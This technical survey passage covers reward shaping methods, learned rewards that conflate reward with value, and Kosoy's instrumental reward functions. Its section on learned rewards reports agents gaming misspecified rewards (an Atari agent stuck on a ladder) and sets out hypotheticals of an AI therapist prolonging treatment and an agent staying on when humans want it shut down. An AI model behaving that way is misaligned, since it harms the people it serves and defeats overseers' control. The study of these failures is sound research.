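Forbes and colleagues observe that an equal total bonus for every action is sufficient but not necessary to preserve the best policy. If the bonus is a second copy of the original reward, every return doubles, so the best policy can't change. Yet the total bonus at the Door is 10 for going and 0 for waiting, so no potential difference can reproduce it.

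Their method, *action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS), changes a bonus only where it would change the agent's choice. Let $Q_E(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ under the original reward, $V_E(s)$ the value of the state under that reward, and $V_I(s)$ the value of the bonuses still to come. For a step with bonus $F$, the method calculates

$$\Omega = V_E(s) - Q_E(s,a) + V_I(s) - \gamma V_I(s') - F.$$

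This correction would make the action's value equal to the state's current value, counting both the reward and the bonus. If the action is worse than the state's current value under the original reward but the bonus would stop it from looking worse, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to keep it worse. If the action is not worse under the original reward but would look worse with the bonus, ADOPS raises the bonus. Otherwise, ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged.

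At the Door, the best policy under the original reward is to go through at once, which earns no bonus, so $V_I$ is 0. For waiting, $\Omega = 10 - 9 + 0 - 0 - 2 = -1$, so ADOPS cuts the bonus from 2 to just under 1. The agent can still collect a positive bonus by waiting forever, but that is now worth just under 10, while going through is still worth 10.

This calculation uses the values of the best policy, which a real agent doesn't have, so the practical version uses the agent's running estimates for its current policy. Forbes and colleagues prove that this version preserves the optimal policies if the estimates are exact and training never settles on a policy that could be improved by changing the action in a single state. Unlike PBIM, the method doesn't need episodes to end, and it allows the bonus to depend on later actions.

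The experiments compared the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, with RND alone as the baseline. They also tested *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), which fades out the bonus during training, and ADOPES, a version of ADOPS that phases in the correction as the agent's estimates improve. In the table, $p$ is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

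| Method | What it does with the bonus | Game score compared with RND alone |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM | Takes it all back at the end of the episode | Zero; one run for each of two versions |
| GRM | Takes each bonus back one step later | Lower; $p$ = 0.009 and 0.031 for two versions, 10 runs each |
| PIES | Fades it to zero halfway through training | Lower; $p$ = 0.059, 20 runs |
| ADOPS | Corrects it where it would change a choice | Higher, with no $p$-value given; 20 runs |
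| ADOPES | Phases the correction in during training | Higher; $p$ = 0.038, 20 runs |

PBIM failed because of the discount rate. The penalty at the end of an episode has to be larger than the bonus it cancels by a factor of $1/\gamma$ for every step between them. With a discount rate of 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, this factor can reach about $10^{19}$. Forbes and colleagues saw penalties of that size, and the agent then settled on standing still. PIES did well at first, but as the bonus approached zero, its score fell and never recovered. Both methods preserve the best policy in theory, but the agents couldn't learn it.

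The evidence that ADOPS beats the older safe methods is fairly strong for this game, since all three versions beat PIES with $p$ below 0.0001. The evidence that it beats RND alone is weaker, because only ADOPES did so with a reported $p$ below 0.05. Forbes and colleagues also ran the baseline with RND's default bonus size, even though a version of ADOPES with half the bonus learned fastest, which suggests that a smaller bonus works better. A comparison with a tuned baseline, in more than one game, would be more convincing.

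### Means and ends in learned rewards

Shaping methods start with a reward the designer trusts and a separate bonus. A reward learned from human choices is a single function, with any reward for means already mixed in. Marklund and colleagues study how much of this mixing an agent can tolerate.

They measure it by comparing three functions of the state. The true reward $r$ covers only what the human wants for its own sake. The optimal value $V_*$ also counts what a state leads to: it is the expected sum of all future rewards, each measured relative to the best long-run average. A learned reward $\hat r$ *conflates* the two if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

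$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1. They call $\beta$ the degree of conflation. At $\beta = 1$, the learned reward is the value function itself.

Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states. The true reward is 0 in the *common state*, −1 in the *means state* (which they call the instrumental goal), and a large number $M$ in the *end state* (their terminal goal). The agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state succeeds only with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and leads to the means state. Moving from the means state always leads to the end state, and from the end state the agent always returns to the common state. They rank policies by average reward per step, without discounting.

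If $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$, an agent that always moves spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one step in each of the others, for an average reward of $(20-1)/17$, or about 1.12. If a learned reward gives 1.5 for the means state instead of −1 and is otherwise correct, always moving earns an average learned reward of $21.5/17$, or about 1.26, but staying in the means state earns 1.5. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true average reward of −1, the lowest possible.

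Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen with any degree of conflation if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. With the numbers above, their conditions give a threshold of about 0.13 for $\beta$. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}000$, the threshold drops to about 0.002, so what counts as a slight error depends on the environment.

Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment sensitive. It has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and high-value states that the agent can visit often but that earn much less than the average reward. The Door example is similar, since the agent can reach the Goal only once but can stand at the Door indefinitely. They prove their theorem only for the three-state example and leave a general version to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real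 learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

The value function makes an ideal potential. Using it this way does no harm, because the agent loses the reward it received for entering a state when it leaves. But giving the agent a state's value as a reward on every visit rewards it for remaining in a promising state.

A common way of learning rewards produces value functions. People watch two short clips of behaviour and choose the better one, and the learner assumes that they compare the total reward within each clip. But people also think about what happens next. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot in a grid with treasure in one corner. If neither clip reaches the treasure, the learner's model predicts that people have no preference, but they would probably choose the clip in which the robot gets closer.

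Suppose people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state. The starting state's reward cancels out, so people's choices depend only on the difference in value between the two final states. The learner treats this difference as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant. In the three-state example, the agent then gets stuck in the means state even if $M$ is barely above 1. For longer clips, they state without proof that the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value and that severe misalignment still follows.

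Restricting the learned reward to states, as inverse reinforcement learning often does, doesn't prevent this, because $V_*$ is a function of the state. An action-dependent reward can do better. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and others on one such reward, the *advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the value of the state. At the Door it is 0 for going and −1 for waiting, the same numbers as under the ideal potential. An exact advantage function preserves the optimal policies when the agent uses it as a reward, but in Knox and others' experiments, agents trained on approximate advantages did poorly.

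Some evidence of conflation comes from trained agents. In a 2018 study discussed by Marklund and colleagues, Ibarz and others trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high as the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top rung instead of going on to the key. This fits the theory well, but it is a single case. In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues see a similar pattern there, but think part of the behaviour has another cause, since the agent seems to receive learned reward for almost catching the suspect.

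The examples outside games are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn from transcripts to value short periods in which a patient resists a compulsion. Because a cured patient no longer needs therapy, the system could collect more reward by repeating short exercises than by building up to a cure. In another example, the human wants the agent to shut down, but the agent stays on to keep collecting reward for steps towards shutdown. This differs from instrumental convergence, in which an agent stays on because doing so helps with some other goal.

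Van Roy describes a possible remedy that he and Marklund proposed in 2024. The learner scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and estimates the reward function and the value function together from people's choices. The agent then optimises only the reward. This corrects the learner's mistaken assumption about how people choose, but the learner has to separate reward from value accurately. In the three-state example with $M = 1{,}000$, an agent that mistakes even 1% of the value for reward still ends up in the means state.

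## Instrumental states and instrumental reward functions

The agents at the Door and on the ladder received a reward signal, even if it measured the wrong thing. An agent with an imperceptible reward receives no such signal, so it needs another way to tell how well it is doing. A natural first approach is to model the world as a POMDP whose reward depends on the hidden state. The formal version of the Flying Spaghetti Monster example in Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* lets us calculate how much an agent can lose with this approach.

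### A reward that leaves no trace

The example has three hidden states, $s_0$, $s_-$ and $s_+$, with rewards of 1/2, 0 and 1. The agent starts in $s_0$ and has two actions, $a_-$ and $a_+$. From every state, one action leads to $s_+$ and the other to $s_-$. The action that leads to $s_+$ is $a_+$ under hypothesis $T_+$ and $a_-$ under hypothesis $T_-$. The agent knows the reward of each state, but every step produces the same observation, whatever the agent does.

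At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that knew the true hypothesis would earn 1/2 at the start and 1 on every later step, for a return of 9.5. An agent that gives both hypotheses equal probability expects 1/2 on every step from any policy, for a return of 5. Its expected *regret*, the return it loses by not knowing the true hypothesis from the start, is therefore 4.5. In general the expected regret is $\tfrac12\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

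One way to avoid hidden rewards is to replace them with their average. After a history $h$, the agent gets

$$\bar R(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s) \mid h\big],$$

where the average runs over all the hypotheses and hidden states that fit the history, weighted by their probability. The agent can compute this number from its own records, so the new reward is perceptible. Every policy also keeps its expected return, because averaging over the hidden facts first and over histories afterwards gives the same result as averaging over everything at once.

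The replacement does change the regret, however. In the example, $\bar R$ is 1/2 after every history, which gives these returns:

| | If $T_+$ is true | If $T_-$ is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward, always taking $a_+$ | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Original reward, best policy | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Averaged reward, any policy | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With the averaged reward, the agent seems to have no regret, since no policy earns more than 5. This is misleading because regret compares the agent with one that knows the environment, and the averaged reward is computed as if that second agent didn't know it either. The first agent does no better than before, but its regret no longer measures how much it is missing.

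Kosoy returned to this point in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 overview of her research programme. Learning theorists usually want a *frequentist guarantee* that the learner approaches the best possible performance in whichever environment is the real one. The averaged reward mixes several possible universes, so a guarantee about it doesn't imply one about the original reward. In the table, always taking $a_+$ is perfect in one universe and nearly worthless in the other, but the averaged reward is 5 in both. The 2019 essay adds the practical objection that the averaged reward is a more complicated function, so a general-purpose learning algorithm may need much more computation to handle it.

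The example becomes learnable if the agent can also look, an action that leaves the state unchanged and shows a 1 in $s_+$, a 0 in $s_-$, and either with equal probability in $s_0$. The agent can take $a_+$ once, look once, and then choose the right action forever. It loses an average of 1/2 on each of two steps, so its expected regret is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.81$, or about 0.86. In this version, each state's reward equals the probability that looking there would show a 1.

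Kosoy's proposal generalises this link between rewards and observations. She puts rewards on states defined by how the environment would respond to the agent, rather than on the hidden states of a POMDP, which are labels that a modeller chooses.

### States defined by their responses

Fix a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. An *instrumental state* is a full description of how the environment would respond, in probabilities, to every future course of action. Kosoy builds these descriptions one step at a time. With no steps left, there is nothing to describe, so there is only one 0-step state. An $(n+1)$-step state $\theta$ specifies two things for each action $a$:

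- the probability $\theta(o \mid a)$ of each observation $o$;
- the $n$-step state that follows each observation that can occur.

The kitchen robot's sensor is wrong one time in ten. If the floor is clean, the next reading is "clean" with probability 0.9 after vacuuming and 0.82 after waiting. If the floor is dirty, these probabilities are 0.74 and 0.10. The one-step instrumental states are the points $(0.9, 0.82)$ and $(0.74, 0.10)$. A two-step state needs ten numbers, because it adds another pair of probabilities for each of the four combinations of action and reading. A three-step state needs 42.

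A robot that considers a clean and a dirty floor equally likely faces a 50:50 mixture of the two states. For the next reading, the mixture is just the average of the two points, $(0.82, 0.46)$. Later steps take more care. Suppose the robot waits and reads "clean". This reading is much more likely if the floor was clean to begin with, so the state that follows can't be a 50:50 mixture too. If $v_c$ and $v_d$ are the states that follow this reading from a clean and a dirty floor, the mixture leads to

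$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.82\,v_c + 0.5 \times 0.10\,v_d}{0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5 \times 0.10} \approx 0.89\,v_c + 0.11\,v_d.$$

Kosoy builds Bayes' rule into the definition by storing each following state $v$ together with the probability $\lambda$ of the observation that leads to it, as the pair $(\lambda v, \lambda)$. To mix two instrumental states, one averages these pairs. Dividing the first entry of the result by the second then gives the correct next state. If an observation is impossible, its pair is $(0,0)$ whatever $v$ is, so two descriptions can't differ only in what would follow that observation.

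Kosoy proves two properties that make instrumental states suitable for defining rewards on. First, if every policy produces the same probabilities of histories from two instrumental states, they are the same state. Experiments can therefore distinguish any two different states statistically, though a single run may reveal very little about which state the agent started in. Second, a lottery that puts the environment in state $\theta$ with probability $\lambda$ and in $\theta'$ otherwise is equivalent to the single state $\lambda\theta + (1-\lambda)\theta'$, because every policy produces the same probabilities of histories from both.

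Kosoy describes an endless future as a sequence of states covering 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps and so on, where dropping the last step of each state gives the one before it. Such a sequence amounts to a complete probabilistic environment. A series of environments converges to a limit environment if, for every $n$, their responses over the first $n$ steps converge to those of the limit. Environments that differ only in the distant future are therefore close to each other, which matters for the definition of a reward.

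Earlier work on *predictive state representations*, or PSRs, had already used predictions as states. A PSR describes a system by the probabilities of future observations under given actions. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, explain that a PSR needs only a core set of these probabilities, because all the others can be computed from them with linear formulas. The core set is never larger than the number of hidden states in the corresponding POMDP. PSRs normally leave out rewards, and Baisero and Amato work out which hidden-state rewards a PSR can express. A PSR compresses the description of one system, whereas Kosoy's space contains every environment with the given actions and observations.

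### Squares, simplexes and mixtures

Suppose an agent can look or listen, and observes a 0 or a 1 either way. Let $p$ be the probability of a 1 after looking and $q$ the probability of a 1 after listening. A one-step instrumental state is a point $(p,q)$, and the space of all such states is a square. At each corner, the observation that would follow each action is certain.

The centre of the square, $(1/2, 1/2)$, is a 50:50 mixture of $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and also of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Looking and listening would have given the same result in the first mixture and opposite results in the second. But the agent can take only one of the two actions on the next step, so a one-step experiment can't distinguish them. If a second step could reveal a difference, the mixtures would be different two-step states.

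This ambiguity disappears when there is only one action, because an $n$-step state is then a probability distribution over sequences of $n$ observations. These distributions form a *simplex*, a shape such as a line segment, triangle or tetrahedron. Each point of a simplex can be written as a mixture of its corners in only one way.

The same contrast appears in physics. Pfister and Wehner (2012), in *If no information gain implies no disturbance, then any discrete physical theory*, compare classical systems, whose states form a simplex, with a toy system called a *gbit*, whose states form a square. A classical state can be interpreted as uncertainty about which corner the system is really in, but for a gbit this interpretation isn't unique. Kosoy likewise concludes that instrumental states are, in general, more than probability distributions over some underlying set of possibilities.

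This limits the rewards a designer can choose. On a triangle, the designer can give the three corners any rewards and fill in the rest by averaging. On the square, averaging along one diagonal must give the same value at the centre as averaging along the other, so

$$R(0,0) + R(1,1) = R(1,0) + R(0,1).$$

Once the designer has chosen the rewards at three corners, the fourth is fixed.

### Rewards that respect mixtures

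Kosoy's first definition is short. An *instrumental reward function* is a continuous affine function from infinite-horizon instrumental states to numbers. On each step, the agent earns the value of the state that the environment is in. (She also defines *semi-instrumental* reward functions, which may depend on the history as well.) *Affine* means that the function respects mixtures:

$$R\big(\lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\nu\big) = \lambda R(\mu) + (1-\lambda) R(\nu).$$

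She justifies this requirement by noting that no experiment can distinguish a mixture of two instrumental states from a lottery between them. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its outcomes. The mixture must therefore have the same value as the lottery, or the reward would again depend on something unobservable.

The product $pq$ shows what goes wrong otherwise. It gives a reward of 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at $(0,0)$. If a hidden card selects one of these points with even odds, a modeller who treats the card as already dealt calculates an expected reward of 1/2. A modeller who treats the result as still random puts the environment at $(1/2,1/2)$ and calculates a reward of 1/4, although both predict the same observations. If the card instead selects $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, the one-step predictions stay the same but the expected reward is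 0, so no single value at $(1/2,1/2)$ can match both averages.

The rewards $p$ and $p - q$ have no such problem. On the square, the affine functions are exactly those of the form $a + bp + cq$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. This rules out some rewards that sound reasonable. For example, $p(1-p)$, which rewards the agent for being in a situation where the result of looking is hard to predict, is not affine. Neither is $\max(p,q)$, the agent's best chance of getting a 1 on the next step. It is 1 at both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but only 1/2 halfway between them, because an agent at the centre doesn't know which action to choose. In general, the expected return of a fixed policy respects mixtures, but the expected return of the best policy does not. This is consistent with the standard result, recalled by Baisero and Amato, that the optimal value over a fixed number of steps in a POMDP is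 a convex, piecewise linear function of the agent's belief.

Physicists make a similar argument about the probabilities of measurement outcomes. Pfister and Wehner reason that if a system is in state $\omega$ with probability $\lambda$ and in state $\tau$ otherwise, the probability of any outcome must be the average of its probabilities in $\omega$ and $\tau$, weighted by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. *Limits on non-local correlations from the structure of the local state space* (2010) states the same requirement and concludes that outcome probabilities are affine functions of the state. This argument needs only the rules of probability, whereas Kosoy's also needs expected-utility theory because it concerns the value of a lottery.

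Someone who rejects expected-utility theory can therefore reject Kosoy's argument for affine rewards. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she describes theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's as evidence for expected utility, though not proof beyond doubt. She puts more weight on the theories built on it, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. That is a reasonable defence of a working assumption, but it won't persuade someone who thinks an agent should avoid risk even when the stakes are already measured in reward.

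The other requirement, continuity, excludes rewards that depend on the indefinite future. For example, if an agent looks on every step, the probability that a 1 ever appears is an affine reward function but not a continuous one. The reward is 1 in every environment of a sequence where the only 1 appears on the first look, then on the second, then on the third and so on. But the sequence converges to an environment that shows only 0s, where the reward is 0. An arbitrarily small change in the environment, as Kosoy's definition measures it, can therefore change the reward from 0 to 1.

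A discounted version is continuous. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the $k$-th look shows a 1, and let the reward be

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} 2^{-k} p_k.$$

Everything after the tenth look can change this reward by less than 0.001.

### Rewards as the results of experiments

Kosoy's second definition starts from what an agent could measure. A *terminable policy* is a way of acting that includes the option to stop and is certain to stop eventually in every possible environment. "Look until a 1 appears" isn't terminable, because it runs forever if only 0s appear. It becomes terminable if the agent also tosses a coin after each look and stops on heads.

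When the experiment stops, a bounded function $r$ gives its record a score. The reward of the state $\mu$ in which the experiment began is the expected score:

$$R_{\pi r}(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu\pi}\big[r(h)\big].$$

Here $\mu\pi$ is the probability distribution over records when the agent follows policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. The reward is the average score the experiment would give if the agent carried it out now, so the agent can earn the reward without carrying it out.

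For the reward $p$, the experiment is to look once and use the observation as the score. For $p - q$, the agent can toss a fair coin. On heads it looks and scores $+2$ times the observation, and on tails it listens and scores $-2$ times the observation. The expected score is

$$\tfrac12(2p) + \tfrac12(-2q) = p - q.$$

The agent never needs to look and listen from the same state, which would usually be impossible. The factor of 2 makes up for measuring each quantity only half the time.

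The product $pq$ has no such experiment. Looking, then listening, and scoring 1 if both show a 1 does not generally measure it, because looking may change the environment or reveal something about it, so the probability of a 1 from listening may no longer be $q$. If a hidden card gives all 1s or all 0s with even odds, this experiment has an expected score of 1/2, whereas $pq$ is 1/4. The experiment measures the probability of two 1s in a row when the agent looks and then listens, which is an instrumental reward function of the two-step state. This probability equals $p$ times the probability of a 1 from listening *after* a 1 from looking, but Kosoy's weighted pairs already contain that product as a single entry, so averaging the pairs also averages the reward.

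Theorem 1 of *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that the two definitions agree. The expected score of any terminable policy with a bounded score is continuous and affine. Conversely, every continuous affine reward with values between 0 and 1 equals the expected score of some terminable policy whose individual scores lie between $-2$ and 2. Restricting rewards to values between 0 and 1 loses no generality, because every continuous reward on this space is bounded and a designer can rescale it.

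Every instrumental reward has an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of it, but the estimate can be very noisy. For example, if $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, the reward $p - q$ is 0.1, but the coin-toss experiment gives only scores of $-2$, 0 or 2.

### Why the two definitions agree

One direction of the proof starts with an experiment and shows that its expected score is continuous and affine. The expected score is affine because it is a sum of scores weighted by the probabilities of the records, and the probability of each record in a mixture of two environments is the average of its probabilities in the two.

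Continuity is harder to prove because an experiment may not have a fixed time limit. Kosoy shows that the probability of an experiment running for more than $n$ steps falls to 0 at a common rate across all environments. If it didn't, there would be a sequence of environments in which the experiment ran for longer and longer with a probability of at least, say, 1%. The space of environments is compact, so a subsequence would converge to an environment in which the experiment had at least a 1% chance of never stopping. That contradicts the definition of a terminable policy. So for a large enough $n$, longer runs hardly affect the expected score in any environment. The records of shorter runs depend only on the first $n$ steps, whose probabilities change continuously with the environment.

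The other direction starts with a continuous affine reward and constructs an experiment for it. For a reward that depends only on the next step, such as $0.8p + 0.2q$, the agent looks with probability 0.8, listens with probability 0.2, and scores the observation. In general, Kosoy starts at the state with the lowest reward and calculates, for each action, how much the reward could rise if only the response to that action changed. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to this possible rise. Kosoy then scales up the score to compensate for the times the agent chooses another action.

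This recipe gives a better experiment for estimating $p - q$ than the one above. The agent still tosses a fair coin. After looking, it scores $+1$ for a 1 and $-1$ for a 0, and after listening it scores $-1$ for a 1 and $+1$ for a 0. The expected score is again $p - q$, but at $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$ its standard deviation is about 1.0 instead of 1.5. Even so, the agent would need about 400 runs to bring the standard error down to 0.05, and an agent can rarely return to the same state 400 times.

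If the reward depends on several steps, the agent repeats the procedure after each observation. The quantity left to measure is then an affine function of the next state and depends on one fewer step. A reward that depends on $n$ steps can therefore be measured by an experiment that ends within $n$ steps.

To measure a reward that depends on the whole future, the agent can choose at random how many observations to make. In the discounted example, where the reward is $\sum_k 2^{-k}p_k$, it picks a number $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, makes $k$ observations and scores the last one. The expected score is exactly the reward. Every run ends, after two observations on average, even though the reward depends on infinitely many steps.

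Kosoy's general proof works in the same way. Continuity implies that, as $n$ grows, the reward differs less and less between environments that agree on their first $n$ steps. She can therefore approximate it by an affine function of the first few steps, then add a correction that uses more steps, and so on. She chooses how many steps each correction uses so that the corrections' maximum sizes, $\delta_0, \delta_1, \dots$, add up to less than 1. Each correction depends on finitely many steps, so it has its own experiment.

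The agent can't run infinitely many experiments, so it picks one at random at the start. With

$$C = 1 + \delta_0 + \delta_1 + \dots,$$

it measures the initial approximation with probability $1/C$ and correction number $k$ with probability $\delta_k/C$. It then multiplies the score by $C$, which makes the expected score equal to the whole reward. The separate experiments have scores between $-1$ and 1, and $C$ is less than 2, which is where the theorem's range of $-2$ to 2 comes from.

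### When measuring spoils the result

The estimate in Theorem 1 is for the state at the start of the experiment, which may be gone by the end. Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, a hypothetical AI that wants to make paperclips. Clippy has a black box with levers on the outside that control mechanical arms inside, which can shape scrap metal. The sounds they produce give some idea of what is happening, but not enough to be sure. A few mice also run around inside and disrupt things.

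The box also has a window with a shutter. Opening the shutter shows Clippy a snapshot of the metal, but it also makes the arms move chaotically and ruin whatever they had made. Clippy can't control the arms while the shutter is open. To make paperclips and keep them, Clippy has to leave the shutter closed most of the time.

The number of paperclips in the box can still be an instrumental reward function. The experiment is to open the shutter, count the paperclips in the snapshot and stop. The score is bounded because the box can hold only a limited number of paperclips. Suppose the box contains three paperclips and the mice leave them alone for ten steps. With the shutter closed, Clippy earns a reward of 3 on each step without seeing any paperclips. If it opens the shutter after the fifth step, it learns that it had three, but it has to start again with scrap.

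An averaged reward would hide this trade-off, because Clippy's return would depend on its expectations about the box's contents rather than on the contents themselves. With the instrumental reward, Clippy has a reason to test its methods occasionally, since a method that seems right may be producing nothing. Kosoy's regret bound addresses how much return an agent must give up for such tests.

The reward function depends on the choice of experiment. If someone stuck a photograph of paperclips to the inside of the glass, a quick count through the window would give the same score as it would for a box full of real paperclips. A longer experiment, such as reaching into the box afterwards, might distinguish the two. Theorem 1 doesn't establish which experiment a designer should choose.

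An instrumental reward function does not depend on how a modeller describes the environment's internal workings. Each hidden state of a POMDP determines how the environment would respond from then on, so it corresponds to an instrumental state and has a reward. Two models with different hidden states can therefore share one reward function. Kosoy contrasts this with Peter de Blanc's 2011 work on "ontological crises", in which he tries to translate a reward from one model of the world into another. Under her definition, a reward that is instrumental from the start does not need to be translated.

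The models must have the same actions and observations, because Kosoy fixes both sets before defining anything else. A robot with a camera and a robot with a microphone have different spaces of instrumental states, even if they are in the same kitchen. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists a similar mismatch as another problem with defining utility on observations, since there is no natural way to say that agents' preferences agree if they observe different things. The 2019 definition allows an agent to care about things it doesn't currently observe, but it still describes them in terms of that agent's sensors.

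## When a state reward is an instrumental reward

Designers usually begin with a model of the environment and put rewards on its hidden states. Such a reward is action-independent, but the hidden states may differ in ways that the agent's observations could never reveal. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that dependences among the instrumental states constrain the rewards a designer can put on a model, but it does not state the constraint as a test. The test below is derived from Kosoy's definitions.

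### Mixtures that no policy can tell apart

Each hidden state $s$ of a finite POMDP corresponds to an instrumental state $I(s)$. If $T(s',o \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ and observing $o$, Kosoy defines the part of $I(s)$ that belongs to action $a$ and observation $o$ as the pair

$$\Big(\sum_{s'} T(s',o \mid s,a)\,I(s'),\ \ \sum_{s'} T(s',o \mid s,a)\Big).$$

As before, the first entry is the next state weighted by the probability of the observation, and the second is that probability. A state reward $R$ is instrumental if some continuous affine function $\rho$ satisfies $\rho(I(s)) = R(s)$ for every hidden state $s$.

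If two lotteries over hidden states give the same probabilities of histories under every policy, they correspond to the same instrumental state. Since $\rho$ respects mixtures, the expected reward of each lottery is the value of $\rho$ at that state. A reward that gives the two lotteries different expected values therefore can't be instrumental.

Suppose $R$ passes this check for all such pairs. Then $\rho$ can be defined on every mixture of the model's instrumental states as the expected reward of the mixture, because every way of writing the same mixture gives the same expected reward. With $n$ hidden states, predictions over the next $n-1$ steps are enough to separate any two lotteries that can be separated, since once a step adds no independent prediction, no later step does either. So $\rho$ is an affine function of finitely many probabilities, and it extends continuously to all environments,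 including those outside the model.

A state reward is therefore instrumental if and only if its expectation is the same under any two mixtures of hidden states that no policy can distinguish.

In linear algebra, a dependence among the instrumental states is a set of numbers $c_s$, not all zero, with

$$\sum_s c_s\,I(s) = 0.$$

These numbers always add up to zero, because the probabilities of the observations after any action add up to one. Moving the negative terms to the other side and rescaling gives two mixtures that no policy can tell apart. The test becomes

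$$\sum_s c_s\,R(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every such dependence.}$$

If there are no dependences, the instrumental states are *affinely independent* and every state reward is instrumental. Two states that respond differently are always affinely independent, so any reward on the clean and dirty states of the kitchen floor is instrumental.

If the designer adds the robot's last action to the state in order to subtract 0.2 from the reward for vacuuming, "clean, just vacuumed" and "clean, just waited" become separate hidden states with different rewards. If nothing in the kitchen records the action, the two states respond identically, so their difference is a dependence and the effort penalty fails. If vacuuming drains a battery whose level the robot can read, the states respond differently. A clean or dirty floor and a full or drained battery then give four states, and an effort penalty passes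 if the battery reading predicts it.

### The coin that hasn't landed

Being able to tell every pair of states apart is not enough. Consider an agent that can only look, and three hidden states:

- A always shows 0.
- B always shows 1.
- C tosses a fair coin on the next look, shows the result, and from then on behaves as A or B.

One look separates A from B. C differs from A because it shows a 1 half the time, and it differs from B for the same kind of reason. But C responds exactly like a lottery that has already chosen A or B with even odds and kept the choice hidden. Both give 0 forever or 1 forever, with probability 1/2 each. The dependence is

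$$\tfrac12 I(A) + \tfrac12 I(B) - I(C) = 0.$$

Rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5 for A, B and C pass, since $0 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. The experiment for this reward is to look once and score the reading. Rewards of 0, 1 and 0.9 fail, because $0 + 0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$. The second reward is higher on average for a coin in the air than for a coin that has landed under a cup, even if nobody could ever find out which of the two it was.

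Suppose the agent has two levers that it can pull only once. One puts the world in C, and the other puts it in A or B at random. Under the failing reward, pulling the first lever gives an expected 0.4 more reward on the next step, and after the next observation the expected rewards are the same. No observation shows which lever is which, so an agent that considers both arrangements equally likely gets 0.2 less reward on average than one that knows.

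A nonlinear function of the predictions can't give C its reward of 0.9, for the same reason that the product $pq$ failed earlier. If $p$ is the probability that the next look shows a 1, then $p$ is 0.5 both in C and when A and B are equally likely, but the expected reward is 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

A new experiment can make the reward instrumental. Suppose the agent can also shake the cup, which rattles in C and is silent in A and B. Let $q$ be the probability of a rattle. The reward $p + 0.4q$ is 0 in A, 1 in B and $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$ in C. The three states are now affinely independent, so any other reward on them would be instrumental too.

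States can be dependent even when none of them is a mixture of the others, as with the four corners of the square in the look-or-listen example. Applying the same test to these corners gives the rule that the two pairs of opposite corners must have the same total reward.

### Rewards in predictive state representations

A closely related condition comes from work on predictive state representations (PSRs). A PSR predicts the outcomes of *tests*, which are sequences of future actions and observations. A test's *outcome vector* lists, for each hidden state, the probability of the test's observations if the agent takes its actions. A *core set* is a largest possible collection of tests whose outcome vectors are linearly independent, and its size is the *rank* of the PSR.

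With the coin's hidden states in the order A, B, C, the test "look and see 1" has the outcome vector $(0, 1, 0.5)$ and "look and see 0" has $(1, 0, 0.5)$. Longer tests add no linearly independent vectors. For example, "see 1 twice" has the same vector as "see 1". The rank is therefore 2, although there are three hidden states.

Baisero and Amato prove that a PSR can represent the rewards of a POMDP with a linear formula exactly when, for each action, the vector of rewards is a linear combination of the core outcome vectors. For a reward that depends only on the hidden state, this condition is the same as the test above. A set of numbers $c_s$ is a dependence among the instrumental states exactly when the entries of every outcome vector, weighted by the $c_s$, sum to zero. A reward vector is a linear combination of the outcome vectors exactly when its entries also sum to zero under every such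 set of weights. The coin reward $(0,1,0.5)$ passes because it is an outcome vector, but $(0,1,0.9)$ fails because it isn't a linear combination of the two outcome vectors. A reward that also depends on the action must pass the test for every action.

The condition itself matches exactly, but the proof that it is necessary needs a stronger assumption. Baisero and Amato assume that every hidden state is reachable, and conclude that the formula can be correct after every history only if the condition holds. As a counterexample, suppose the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, stays there forever, and always sees the same thing. The rewards in the two states are 0 and 1. Both states are reachable, but the agent's belief stays at 50:50, so a constant reward of 0.5 matches the expected reward after every history, even though the reward vector $(0,1)$ fails the condition. The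 proof works if the beliefs the agent can reach span the whole state space, or if the formula must be correct from any starting belief. Kosoy's definition requires correctness from any starting belief, because it assigns a reward to each hidden state and not only to the agent's average over them.

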